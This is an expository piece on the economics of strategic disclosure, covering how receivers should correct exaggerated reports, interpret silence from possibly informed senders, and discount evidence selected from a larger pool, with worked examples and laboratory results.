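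Suppose the truth follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and c = 1. If every sender gains exactly 1 for each unit increase in the reader's belief, each exaggerates by 1, so a report of 2 means the truth is 1.

Now let the gain vary between senders, also normally, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. (About one sender in six then wants a *lower* estimate.) Let w be the amount by which the receiver's estimate rises for each unit of the report. A sender with gain g exaggerates by g × w, because a receiver who responds less makes exaggeration less rewarding. The receiver can subtract the average exaggeration, w, but what remains is the truth plus noise with variance w². For normal distributions, the correct weight on a noisy figure is the variance of the truth divided by the total variance:

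w = 1 / (1 + w²), so w = 0.68

A report of 2 now leads to an estimate of 0.68 × (2 − 0.68) = 0.90. This is close to the earlier estimate of 1, but the receiver was certain then and now has a remaining variance of 0.32. The receiver can't tell, for example, whether the report came from a sender with an ordinary motive and a true value of 1.32 or from one with twice the usual motive and a true value of 0.64.

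Higher stakes make this worse. If every sender's gain doubles, the weight falls to 0.50 and the remaining variance rises from 0.32 to 0.50. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a related model in which people differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to game and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the actions to more observers can therefore make them less informative to those already watching. In the calculation above, a second audience that mattered as much to senders as the first would double the gain and so raise the first audience's remaining variance to 0.50.

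Doubling the lying cost, by contrast, raises the weight to 0.85 and cuts the remaining variance to 0.15, because senders with different motives then exaggerate by more similar amounts.

### When the literal truth is itself imprecise

Even an honest report can miss the truth if the available language is too crude. A student's grades may overstate ability, and accounting rules may assign a transaction a value that the manager knows is wrong. Bertomeu and Cheynel model the literally true report as the truth plus a language error, both of which the sender knows. The sender pays a lying cost, such as a fine for misstated accounts, for departing from the literally true report. The sender also pays a *deception cost*, such as damages owed to misled investors, that grows with the square of the gap between the receiver's estimate and what the sender believes.

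Let the sender know the truth exactly, let the truth and the language error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and set c = 1. With no deception cost, the sender has no reason to remove the language error and reports

report = truth + language error + w

where w is again the weight that the receiver gives the report. After subtracting w, the receiver has a figure that is half truth and half noise in terms of variance, so w = 1/2. A report of 2 therefore implies 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75, and a variance of 0.50 remains. Making the lying cost larger or smaller changes the amount to subtract, which is w/c, but the report stays equally noisy.

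A deception cost gives the sender a reason to correct for the language. A student whose grades overstate her ability now has something to lose if the employer believes them. Writing e for the weight of the deception cost, Bertomeu and Cheynel's equation for w in this example is

e × w² + (2c − e) × w − c = 0

With c = 1 and e = 1, this becomes w² + w − 1 = 0, so w = 0.62. The sender passes on 72% of the language error and multiplies differences in the true value by 1.17. The receiver subtracts 0.62 from a report of 2 and multiplies the result by 0.62, which gives 0.85. The remaining variance falls from 0.50 to 0.28. If senders and receivers keep adjusting to each other, receivers end up at the same weight whether they start by believing every report or by ignoring all of them.

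The deception cost therefore makes the report both more informative and more exaggerated. Receivers put more weight on a more informative report, so each extra unit of exaggeration benefits the sender more. A higher lying cost keeps senders closer to the literal language, which reduces the exaggeration but brings back the language error.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Weight on report | Average exaggeration | Remaining variance | Sender's expected cost |
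|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.0001 | 49 |

The reports from the sender in the last row are almost perfectly informative, even though they are the furthest from the truth. A receiver who judged these senders by that distance would trust this one least and the one in the third row most.

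### The paradox of very small lying costs

The last row illustrates a general result that the report comes to reveal everything the sender knows as the lying cost, c, shrinks towards zero and the deception cost stays constant. Senders who lose almost nothing by departing from the literal language can remove nearly all of its error, and the deception cost gives them a reason to. Receivers then move their estimate almost one for one with the report. The sender therefore gains about 1 from each extra unit of exaggeration, and exaggerates by about 1/c before the lying cost makes going further not worthwhile. The total lying cost is then about (c/2) × (1/c)² = 1/(2c), which grows without limit as c shrinks.

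The result fails if the lying cost is exactly zero, because nothing then ties the report to its literal meaning and receivers have no starting point from which to subtract. Of the straight-line reporting rules that Bertomeu and Cheynel study, only an uninformative one remains, so senders who want to convey anything have to use the coarse categories of cheap talk. The paradox also disappears without a deception cost, since the weight then stays at 0.50 however small the lying cost is.

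Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally, and a sender facing such costs would probably prefer to say nothing. The limit also requires a scale with no maximum. In Kartik's model, which has a maximum, very small lying costs instead cause reports to cluster at the highest score.

In the example, combining a very large deception cost with a lying cost of c = 1 achieves nearly full revelation at a lower expected cost to the sender, close to 1. A penalty could instead depend on the lie and the deception together, so that a false statement that misleads nobody is punished only lightly. With this joint penalty alone, senders pass on exactly half of the language error and the remaining variance is 0.15, however heavy the penalty. To judge how informative a source's figures are, a receiver therefore needs to know what the source is punished for, as well as how severely.

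### When senders measure honesty against a private standard

A financial analyst may justify a price target with a valuation model that no client has seen. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who are worse off if they move their report away from a private anchor like this model, which may have little to do with the truth. Two analysts who agree about a company can publish different targets because their models differ. This variety fills gaps that a shared standard can leave, such as the unused scores between 90 and 100 in the referee example, although reports may still cluster at the ends of the scale.

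If the anchor is the truth plus noise, and all the variances and cost weights are 1, the receiver's weight is again 0.62. The size of the sender's bias does not affect this weight. A sender who wants the estimate to be 2 units too high exaggerates twice as much on average as one who wants it 1 unit too high, but a receiver who knows the bias can subtract twice as much, so both reports are equally informative.

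A report can be informative even when the anchor is pure noise. In this model the sender wants an estimate close to the truth plus a bias, so a sender with good news wants a higher estimate and pulls the report further up from the same anchor. With suitable values, half the variance in the report comes from the truth, and the receiver's uncertainty falls by half. But this requires an exact match between the reporting cost and the amount of noise, and even then many weights are possible in equilibrium, so the receiver would need to know which one the sender expects.

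Bertomeu also finds that small reporting costs lead to nearly full revelation. The sender with the worst news has no reason to exaggerate, and each sender with better news incurs just enough extra cost to deter senders with worse news from imitating it. If there is a worst possible state, these extra costs add up to a finite amount. For true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a desired excess of 0.25, the average cost approaches 0.125. If the news can always be worse, the sum has no starting point and the expected cost is infinite.

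Many analysts publish a label such as "buy" or "hold" next to the number. If the analyst can choose any label without penalty, and does so before the model produces its figure, the same price target should lead to a higher estimate under "buy" than under "hold", because the label has already narrowed the range of likely values. When the analyst's and reader's interests are very close, labels alone serve both better than labels with numbers, because the numbers give the analyst more reason to choose the higher label and force the categories to be wider. Labels with numbers are still better than numbers alone. In an example with a larger conflict of interest, labels with numbers work better than either alone.

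### Subtract or shrink

To correct a reported figure, the receiver has to ask whether the exaggeration is predictable or variable. A predictable exaggeration calls for subtraction, whatever its size. A variable one calls for shrinking the figure towards the receiver's prior estimate as well. If the exaggeration is unrelated to the truth and both are normally distributed, one formula covers both cases:

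estimate = prior mean + weight × (report − average exaggeration − prior mean)

weight = variance of the truth / (variance of the truth + variance of the exaggeration)

Suppose candidates are worth 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a letter gives a score of 90 on a scale with no effective upper limit. If all referees add exactly 10 points, the corrected score of 80 gets a weight of 1, and the candidate is worth 80. If referees add 10 points on average with a standard deviation of 5, the weight is 100/125 = 0.8 and the best estimate is 76. With a standard deviation of 10, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 70. Language errors count here as part of the variation in exaggeration, unless the sender has a reason to remove them.

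Either correction can go wrong if the receiver applies it to the wrong kind of source. Shrinking the ratings of perfectly consistent referees toward the average will underrate strong candidates and overrate weak ones. If the referees are erratic, a receiver who only subtracts 10 points from each rating will tend to pick the candidates whose referees exaggerated most.

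## Interpret silence from an informed sender

A sender can publish nothing, which leaves the receiver no figure to subtract from or shrink. The receiver then has to work out which senders would rather stay silent.

Suppose a school awards the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. Job applicants can show an employer their certificate or leave it out, but they cannot forge one. Each applicant wants the employer to estimate their grade as highly as possible, and the employer knows that every applicant has a certificate. How should the employer estimate the grade of an applicant who leaves it out?

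1. Suppose the employer assumes the average grade, 3. Applicants with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their certificates. The applicants who gain nothing by disclosing have a 1, 2 or 3, and their average is 2.
2. If the employer lowers the estimate to 2, applicants with a 3 show their certificates too. The average of the rest is 1.5.
3. If the employer lowers the estimate to 1.5, applicants with a 2 also disclose. Only applicants with a 1 are still silent, and the employer should read a missing certificate as a 1.

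The process cannot stop while the silent group contains more than one grade, because the best applicants in that group are above its average and would gain by disclosing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this unraveling argument in 1981, and it works for any number of grades.

### What unraveling requires

The argument rests on five assumptions, and the employer's reading changes if any of them fails.

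- *The receiver knows that the sender has evidence.* If some applicants have lost their certificates, a missing one no longer proves a low grade.
- *Disclosure is free.* If the school charges for a copy, applicants with poor grades may prefer to save the fee.
- *The receiver can verify what the sender discloses.* If applicants could print their own certificates at no cost or risk, all of them would claim a 5, and the report would be cheap talk.
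- *The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push the estimate.* Suppose half of the applicants want to look weak, perhaps to qualify for extra training, and the employer cannot tell which half. Applicants with a 1 or 2 who want to look strong stay silent, and so do applicants with a 4 or 5 who want to look weak. The average silent grade is 3. Full disclosure is impossible here, because any reading of silence would suit someone.
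- *The receiver is sceptical.* Suppose 60% of employers naively read silence as a 3 and applicants cannot tell which employers these are. Even if the other 40% read it as a 1, an applicant with a 2 can expect an average estimate of 2.2 by staying silent. Applicants with a 1 and a 2 therefore both hide their grades, and a sophisticated employer should read silence as 1.5.

### When the sender may have no evidence

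In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye published a model without the assumption that the sender is informed, and Jung and Kwon developed it in 1988. Suppose the value the receiver wants to know is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender has proof of the value with probability 1/2, and a sender without proof cannot show that they have none.

An informed sender discloses any value above some threshold t and hides the rest. The silent senders are then a mixture of uninformed ones, whose average value is 1/2, and concealing ones, whose average value is t/2. A sender exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing t and by staying silent, so t has to equal the average value of everyone who is silent:

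t = (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × t × t/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The receiver should therefore estimate 0.41 after silence. A silent sender is concealing a value with probability t/(1 + t), or about 0.29, and the concealed value averages 0.21.

Unraveling starts here too, but soon stops. If the receiver at first takes silence to mean a value of 0.5, informed senders below 0.5 stay silent, which lowers the average silent value to 0.417. Senders between 0.417 and 0.5 then disclose, and the average falls to 0.414. It falls no further because uninformed senders also stay silent.

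If the sender has evidence with probability p, then by the same calculation the sender stays silent with probability √(1 − p), and a silent sender is hiding evidence with probability 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the sender has evidence | Estimate after silence | Chance of silence | Chance that silence is concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
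| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Even when 99 senders in 100 have evidence, one silent sender in ten has nothing to hide.

Sometimes the only evidence that can exist is unfavorable to the sender, and silence is then the best report the sender can make. Jiang (2022), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games*, gives the example of an aircraft maker that asks the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify a design. The design is equally likely to be good or bad. The maker of a bad design has evidence of failures with probability 2/3, and the maker of a good design never has any. The regulator approves only if the probability that the design is good is at least 2/3.

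If makers disclosed every failure, silence would raise the probability of a good design to 3/4 and the regulator would approve. But makers with failures would then hide them. If they hid all of them, silence would leave the probability at 1/2 and the regulator would reject every design. A maker who is certain to be rejected has no reason to prefer hiding a failure to disclosing it, so any rate of hiding from 1/4 upwards is an equilibrium, and the probability of a good design given silence can be anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. Jiang shows that small changes to the assumptions determine which equilibrium results. If makers get a tiny reward for honesty, they hide a quarter of their failures, and the probability given silence is 2/3. If they are instead slightly unsure how lenient the regulator is, they hide every failure, and the probability stays at 1/2.

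### Which beliefs make a receiver more sceptical

In Dye's model, a receiver who thinks evidence is more likely to exist draws a less favorable conclusion from silence. The comparison is harder when a sender might have several kinds of evidence and show only some of it. For example, a prosecutor might have DNA results, witnesses, both or neither.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a receiver who expects more evidence than another receiver does will respond less favourably, or at best equally favourably, to every possible report, whatever she wants to achieve. She expects more evidence if, in every pair of senders where one could pass for the other by leaving something out, she thinks the better-equipped sender relatively more likely than the other receiver does. If the two receivers consider the same senders possible, no other difference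 in belief has this effect for all goals. The theorem assumes that the sender and receiver play the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

Rappoport uses the result to explain the "CSI effect", a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. These jurors expect more forensic evidence to be available, so they infer more from its absence.

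Expecting more evidence on average is not enough. Suppose a seller has at most two customer reviews, each equally likely to be good or bad, and shows only the good ones. Two buyers disagree about how many reviews such sellers have:

| | No reviews | One review | Two reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's belief | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Ben's belief | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.0 |

A seller shows one good review. Either it is the only one, or the seller is hiding a bad one. Anna thinks having one review is as common as having two, so she puts the chance of a hidden bad review at 1/2. Ben thinks having two is twice as common as having one, so he puts it at 2/3. Anna is less suspicious of this report even though she expects more reviews on average.

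The theorem also applies when some senders are honest, meaning that they would always disclose what they know. Silence from an honest sender is less worrying, and Rappoport shows that a strategic sender benefits when receivers think honest senders are more common. In Dye's example, if half of the informed senders always disclose, the estimate after silence rises from 0.41 to 0.45 and the chance of concealment falls from 0.29 to 0.18.

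### When disclosure costs something

Now suppose that every sender has evidence but disclosing it costs 0.1, perhaps for an audit or because competitors will learn from it. Robert Verrecchia analysed such costs in 1983. Values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and senders with values below a threshold t stay silent, so the receiver estimates t/2 after silence. A sender at the threshold does equally well by disclosing, which yields t − 0.1, or by staying silent, which yields t/2, so t = 0.2. The worst fifth of senders therefore stay silent, and the receiver should value each of them at 0.1.

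The two reasons for silence lead to different conclusions. With a disclosure cost, a silent sender is always hiding a value, but the receiver knows that the value is below 0.2. In Dye's example, a silent sender usually has nothing to hide, and the value could be anywhere up to 1.

Both reasons can apply at once. If the sender has evidence with probability 1/2, adding a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.52, but raises the estimate after silence only from 0.414 to 0.418. The estimate changes little because the additional senders who stay silent have values close to the average of those who were already silent.

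Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both cases as examples of one model, in which each sender has a disclosure cost that the receiver cannot see. Dye's model is the case where the cost is either zero or infinite, and Verrecchia's is the case where it is the same for everyone. If V is the receiver's estimate after silence, then in every version

V = average value of senders whose value minus disclosure cost is below V

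Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can occur even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to what economists often say. If the worst possible value is zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever no sender's cost exceeds the value disclosed. A fixed cost of 0.1 does not meet this condition, because it exceeds the value the weakest senders would disclose.

Suppose instead that disclosure costs 40% of the value. The average cost is then 0.2, twice the fixed cost in the earlier example, yet everyone discloses. If the receiver took silence to mean a value of V, senders would stay silent only if 60% of their value was less than V. Their average value would be at most V/1.2, which is below V, so the receiver would keep lowering the estimate until it reached zero. Unraveling depends on the cost to the senders with the lowest values, which is now close to zero.

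If disclosure costs senders 60% of their value, two opposite interpretations of silence can each be correct in equilibrium. Everyone discloses if receivers value silent senders at 0, but nobody does if receivers value them at the average of 0.5, because even the best sender, worth 1, would keep only 0.4 by disclosing. To choose between equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues ask whether senders could credibly propose a more favorable interpretation of their silence. When everyone discloses, all senders would rather stay silent and be valued at 0.5, and that valuation would be correct if they all did so. The test therefore selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure, and full disclosure passes only if no other equilibrium exists.

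Full disclosure can also survive a fixed cost when very bad values are fairly common. Bertomeu and colleagues use the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. In their example, the average of all values below any negative threshold is exactly 1 lower than the threshold, so the receiver underestimates a silent sender at the threshold by 1. If disclosure costs only 0.5, this sender will always disclose, however low the threshold is. (The gap is even wider for positive thresholds.) With a normal distribution, the gap shrinks towards zero as the threshold falls, so some senders always do better by staying silent.

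If disclosure costs vary between senders, a sender with good news may stay silent because its cost is high, and a sender with bad news may disclose it because its cost is low. Companies often publish bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 annual observations of firms that could publish a forecast of their earnings. They measured earnings relative to what analysts expected, in standard deviations. Firms whose earnings later matched expectations had published a forecast about 34% of the time, and firms that beat expectations by one standard deviation had done so about 38% of the time. According to the fitted model, investors should expect a silent firm's earnings to be only 0.11 standard deviations below the analysts' figure. This estimate assumes that disclosure costs are unrelated to earnings, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

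### When the sender can choose the date

The senders discussed so far decide once whether to disclose, but many senders can also wait. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, Kolb and Zhou (2026) study a sender who obtains one piece of evidence at a random time and always wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible. The state changes over time, so the evidence goes out of date. The meaning of silence depends on whether the evidence has a verifiable date.

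Suppose a company's condition switches between good and bad, staying in each state for a year on average, and the receiver starts with a probability of 1/2 that it is good. The company gets evidence of its condition after two years on average. If the evidence is dated, the company gains nothing by holding back good news, because the date would show how old the news is. Silence therefore slightly lowers the probability that the company's condition is good.

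Disclosing fresh bad evidence would lower the receiver's belief in a good condition to zero. As the evidence ages, the company becomes more likely to have recovered, so the belief that disclosure would produce rises towards 1/2. The company discloses when this belief reaches the belief under silence. Solving Kolb and Zhou's equations for this example gives a delay of about 14 months. After the first 14 months, the receiver should put the probability of a good condition at 0.45 for as long as the silence lasts.

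Without dates, the company can present old good news as new. If it waits a little before reporting, the receiver's belief is lower in the meantime, but then starts to decay from 1 at a later date. The company loses little by waiting if the receiver already thinks well of it. In this example, a company that discounts the future at 50% a year will hold back at least some good evidence if the receiver's initial probability is above 0.6.

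When a bad condition is permanent, Kolb and Zhou find an equilibrium with up to three phases. The company first stockpiles any good evidence, then releases it at random times, and eventually discloses good evidence as soon as it arrives. During the stockpiling phase, the receiver has no reason to treat silence as a sign that the company lacks good evidence, because the company stays silent whether or not it has any.

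Silence therefore justifies more suspicion when evidence is dated. Kolb and Zhou prove that the correct belief after silence is then the lowest that any reporting strategy could justify. Without dates, the correct belief can be higher, because some silent senders may be holding good news. Dates also help receivers get good news sooner and can lead senders to disclose bad news they would otherwise hide.

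Asking for evidence early does not always help the receiver. Rappoport considers an investor who can hear from an entrepreneur both before and during the final pitch. The early report never helps, whatever the investor's goals and beliefs, if and only if the evidence at any stage reveals the whole sequence of investigations that produced it. For example, test results for a prototype show that someone first built the prototype.

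### Whether people read silence correctly

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling with a simple laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, so senders gained by staying silent.

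*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on this experiment with a game that closely matches the five-grade example. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is more accurate.

Senders disclosed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. After silence, receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers. If each number came up equally often, these rates imply that the average hidden number was around 2, and at most 2.4. The receivers in effect stopped at the first step of the unraveling argument. But a receiver who followed it to the end and guessed 1 would have been too low by about as much as the others were too high.

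In another version, each sender had two numbers and could show both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected that seeing only one number would make receivers more suspicious of the missing one. Senders expected this too and disclosed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, twice the earlier share. Yet the receivers' guesses and stated beliefs hardly changed.

Senders, like receivers, sometimes depart from the theory. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which some senders failed to disclose even though the receiver was a computer and so could not be naive. Farina and Leccese also report that two experiments in which senders might have no evidence, as in Dye's model, broadly matched the theory's predictions.

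Sellers withhold information in real markets as well. Farina and Leccese cite Mathios's study of nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie's study of restaurant hygiene grade cards. This evidence is harder to interpret than the laboratory results because a restaurant that does not display its grade may be relying on naive customers or may be avoiding a disclosure cost. The experimenters could rule out the second explanation because disclosure in their game was free and every sender was informed.

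Feedback reduces the error. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not repeatedly learn what silent senders had been hiding. In a version of the experiment with feedback, the gap between behaviour and theory tended to disappear as people learned, and two earlier laboratory studies had found the same. Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos similarly found that American streetcar companies in the 1890s disclosed more as the market gained experience. A receiver should therefore ask how often a silent sender's audience has found out what earlier silences concealed. If the audience is experienced, the sender gains little by hiding a mediocre result, so silence is more likely to mean a very bad one.

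## Discount evidence chosen from a larger pool

A sender with plenty of evidence rarely needs to stay silent, because some of it is bound to be favourable. Mutual fund companies, for example, run many funds and advertise the best performers. Every figure in such an advertisement can be true, but the reader still needs to ask how many funds the company chose from.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled this problem with a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has N pieces of data about a product, cannot misreport any of them, and earns more when the buyer buys more. The buyer has time to take in only K of them. Given the product's quality, the pieces are independent, and a higher value is always better news. In equilibrium the salesman reports the K best pieces, and the buyer assumes that each of the other N − K is no better than the worst one shown.

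The buyer can assume this because a salesman who was hiding something better would have shown it instead of the worst item on display and sold more. The buyer cannot conclude anything stronger, because the hidden items might be slightly worse than that item or much worse. But if the salesman shows fewer than K items, the unraveling argument applies to the empty places, and the buyer should assume the worst about them.

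### The best ball from an urn

Farina and colleagues used a simple version of this model in their experiment. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow and contains balls marked A, B, C or D in these proportions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and can show the receiver up to K of them. The sender always wants the receiver to believe the urn is red.

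If the sender drew one ball and it is an A, the probability of a red urn is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If the sender drew ten balls and reported the best one, an A, the receiver learns only that the ten included at least one A. A red urn produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.55<sup>10</sup> = 0.997, and a yellow urn with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.651. The probability of a red urn is therefore 0.997/(0.997 + 0.651) = 0.60. With fifty balls, almost every sender has an A to show, so the probability is 0.50.

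The same method gives the probability of a red urn after other reports:

| Balls shown | Nothing else drawn | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.008 | almost 0 |
| A, A, A | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| A, B, B | 0.88 | 0.08 | almost 0 |

A naive receiver would use the first column whatever the size of the pool. The mistake is worst in the last row, where an A and two Bs look like good evidence for a red urn. If they are the best three of ten, the other seven contain no A, and a red urn would rarely produce only one A in ten.

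### Why a poor best item lowers belief

A single B is slightly more common in the red urn, so on its own it is weak evidence for red, but if it is the best of ten, it is strong evidence for yellow, by about 127 to 1. The same reasoning applies to arguments. If an advocate has had every chance to search for good arguments and the best one they offer is weak, the listener should believe the conclusion less than before, even if the argument has some merit.

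Statisticians call the hidden items *censored*: the receiver knows that they lie below some value but not where. When no two items can tie, the likelihood ratio for a report of the best K items has two factors:

likelihood ratio = (ratio for the K items at face value) × (P(an item is below the worst one shown | A) / P(an item is below the worst one shown | B))<sup>N − K</sup>

The second factor discounts for selection. If the sender wants the receiver to believe in state A, items tend to be higher in that state, so this factor is below 1. It shrinks as the pool grows and as the worst item shown gets worse.

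Suppose a skilled fund company beats the market by 1 point on average and an unskilled one by 0. Individual funds vary independently around these averages, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A fund that beat the market by 2 points favours skill by 4.5 to 1 at face value. If it is the best of the company's ten funds, a discount factor of 0.26 reduces this to 1.2 to 1. A fund that beat the market by 1 point favours skill by 1.6 to 1 if chosen at random, but as the best of ten it is evidence *against* skill by 66 to 1. To support the claim of skill, a randomly chosen fund has to beat the market by more than 0.5 points, and the best of ten by more than about 1.95.

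The receiver needs to be sure that the sender was looking for the best item and had room to present it. A poor argument from someone who has barely thought about the question is close to a random draw, so the receiver can take it nearly at face value.

### When selected evidence is better than a random sample

When a sender chooses from a larger pool, favourable items become weaker evidence and unfavourable ones become stronger. The first change happens because more senders in the bad state can find an item as good as those from the good state, which Farina and colleagues call the imitation effect. The second, which they call the revelation effect, happens because failing to find such an item in a larger pool is stronger evidence of the bad state.

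Farina and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the state and the belief of a receiver who interprets every report correctly. If the sender shows one ball, the correlation is 0.48 when that ball is the only one drawn, 0.45 when it is the best of 10, and 0.05 when it is the best of 50. If the sender shows three balls, the correlation rises from 0.70 when only 3 are drawn to 0.85 when 10 are drawn, then falls to 0.24 when 50 are drawn. Such a receiver would therefore prefer the best three of 10 balls to three balls drawn at random.

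Informativeness must eventually fall to zero in this example because a sender with enough balls can always show the highest grade. When there is no highest value, informativeness may keep rising. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives conditions on the tail of the distribution under which it does.

In the fund example, whether the best of ten funds is more informative than one chosen at random depends on the upper tail of the distribution. Suppose the company's average could now be any number, and the receiver has no prior view of it. After seeing one randomly chosen fund, the receiver has an estimate of that average with a variance of 1. If the variation is normal, the best of ten is on average 1.54 points above the company's average, so the receiver subtracts 1.54. The variance is then only 0.34, because the top of a normal distribution thins out so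 fast that the best of ten varies less than a single draw. If the variation instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, also with a variance of 1, the best of ten leaves a variance of 1.55, and the receiver would rather see one fund at random.

These comparisons assume that the receiver knows the pool and makes the right correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes three points at which selection can enter a medical trial: which patients enter the trial, which of them get the treatment, and which results the researcher reports. Sorensen (2017) cites a study by Schulz and colleagues in which treatment effects were up to 41% larger when trials did not properly conceal which group the next patient would join. Doctors who can foresee the group can steer healthier patients towards the treatment. Readers can discount the result if they know this happened,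 but they may have no way to tell from the published figures.

A receiver who discounts correctly is still worse off than one who gets a well-chosen item. *Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who has n true anecdotes and can pass on one. If the receiver can see how the sender chooses, the sender does best to pick an anecdote close to their own best estimate, which is the most informative choice. If the receiver can't see this, a sender with even slightly different preferences is tempted to pick an extreme anecdote. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the sender is no more persuasive on average. But extreme anecdotes are thinly spread, which makes them a less precise guide to the truth, so both are worse off. When the distribution has fat tails, a receiver may therefore do better to ask someone with similar preferences and only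 a few anecdotes than an expert with a vast number and a different agenda.

### How people select and how others read them

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University and assigned each to one of six treatments. The sender drew N balls (N = K, 10 or 50) and could show K of them (K = 1 or 3). Both players knew K and N, and the sender also saw the colour of the urn. Receivers stated a probability that the urn was red and earned more for accurate answers, while senders earned more when that probability was higher. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds but met a new partner in each. After every round, both players learned the colour of the urn and which balls the sender could have shown. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

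| Balls shown, drawn | Places filled | Predicted informativeness | Informativeness of senders' reports | Informativeness of receivers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

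(The predictions differ slightly from the correlations given earlier because they use the balls that the students actually drew.)

When senders had no extra balls to choose from, they left about a third of the places empty. In theory, senders should hide only Ds, which would leave at most 22% to 27% of places empty. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they hardly ever left a place empty and showed better balls instead. Over 15 rounds, 24% of senders always followed the best-K strategy, and 56% followed it at least 80% of the time.

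Senders' reports were much more informative than predicted when N was 50. Farina and colleagues attribute this to a minority of senders they call *deception averse*. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, even though they had As and could have shown them without lying. In the treatment with three balls from fifty, 17% of senders behaved this way. They earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the theory.

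A few senders who never show an A from a yellow urn can make reports much more informative. Suppose senders draw 50 balls and show one, and one sender in six is of this kind. The probability of a red urn after an A is then 0.55 instead of 0.50, and any other ball is almost conclusive evidence of yellow. The predicted informativeness rises from 0.05 to 0.31, close to the 0.38 that senders achieved in the experiment.

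Receivers understood selection but did not allow for it enough. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average when that ball was the only one drawn, which was correct, and at 0.64 when it was chosen from fifty. Across all six treatments, the average guess was 5 to 12 percentage points above the best guess given how senders behaved.

Silence and selection led to errors of similar size. When N equalled K, guesses after an empty report were 10 points too high with one ball and 15 points too high with three. When N was larger than K, guesses after a full report were between 5 and 12 points too high. Selection caused more error overall because nearly every report from a large pool was selected, whereas receivers saw an empty report in only about a third of rounds with one ball and less often with three. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of sophisticated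 and naive receivers would produce this pattern. As a rough guide, if sophisticated receivers said 0.50 after an A from fifty and naive ones said 0.82, an average of 0.64 would mean that about 44% were naive.

Fifteen rounds of feedback had not removed the error, although feedback tended to do so in the experiments on silence.

### Why requiring K items does little

Governments often respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory. A rule that senders must show exactly K items has almost no effect when N is large, because senders already show K items and the rule still lets them choose which ones.

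When N equals K, the rule stops senders from hiding bad items, but it also stops deception-averse senders from holding back a misleading A. Farina and colleagues estimate that it would slightly reduce the informativeness of senders' reports, by 0.02 with one ball and 0.04 with three. Receivers might still benefit, since unselected evidence is easier to interpret. In a simulation of the one-ball treatment, the informativeness of receivers' guesses stayed at 0.32 if they read reports as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule led them to read each ball correctly on average.

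Requiring the sender to report more items works better. In theory, raising the required number, K, always makes the report more informative for a given pool. With ten balls, raising K from one to three increases the predicted correlation from 0.45 to 0.85. A recruiter could ask for two letters of recommendation instead of one, if someone has time to read both.

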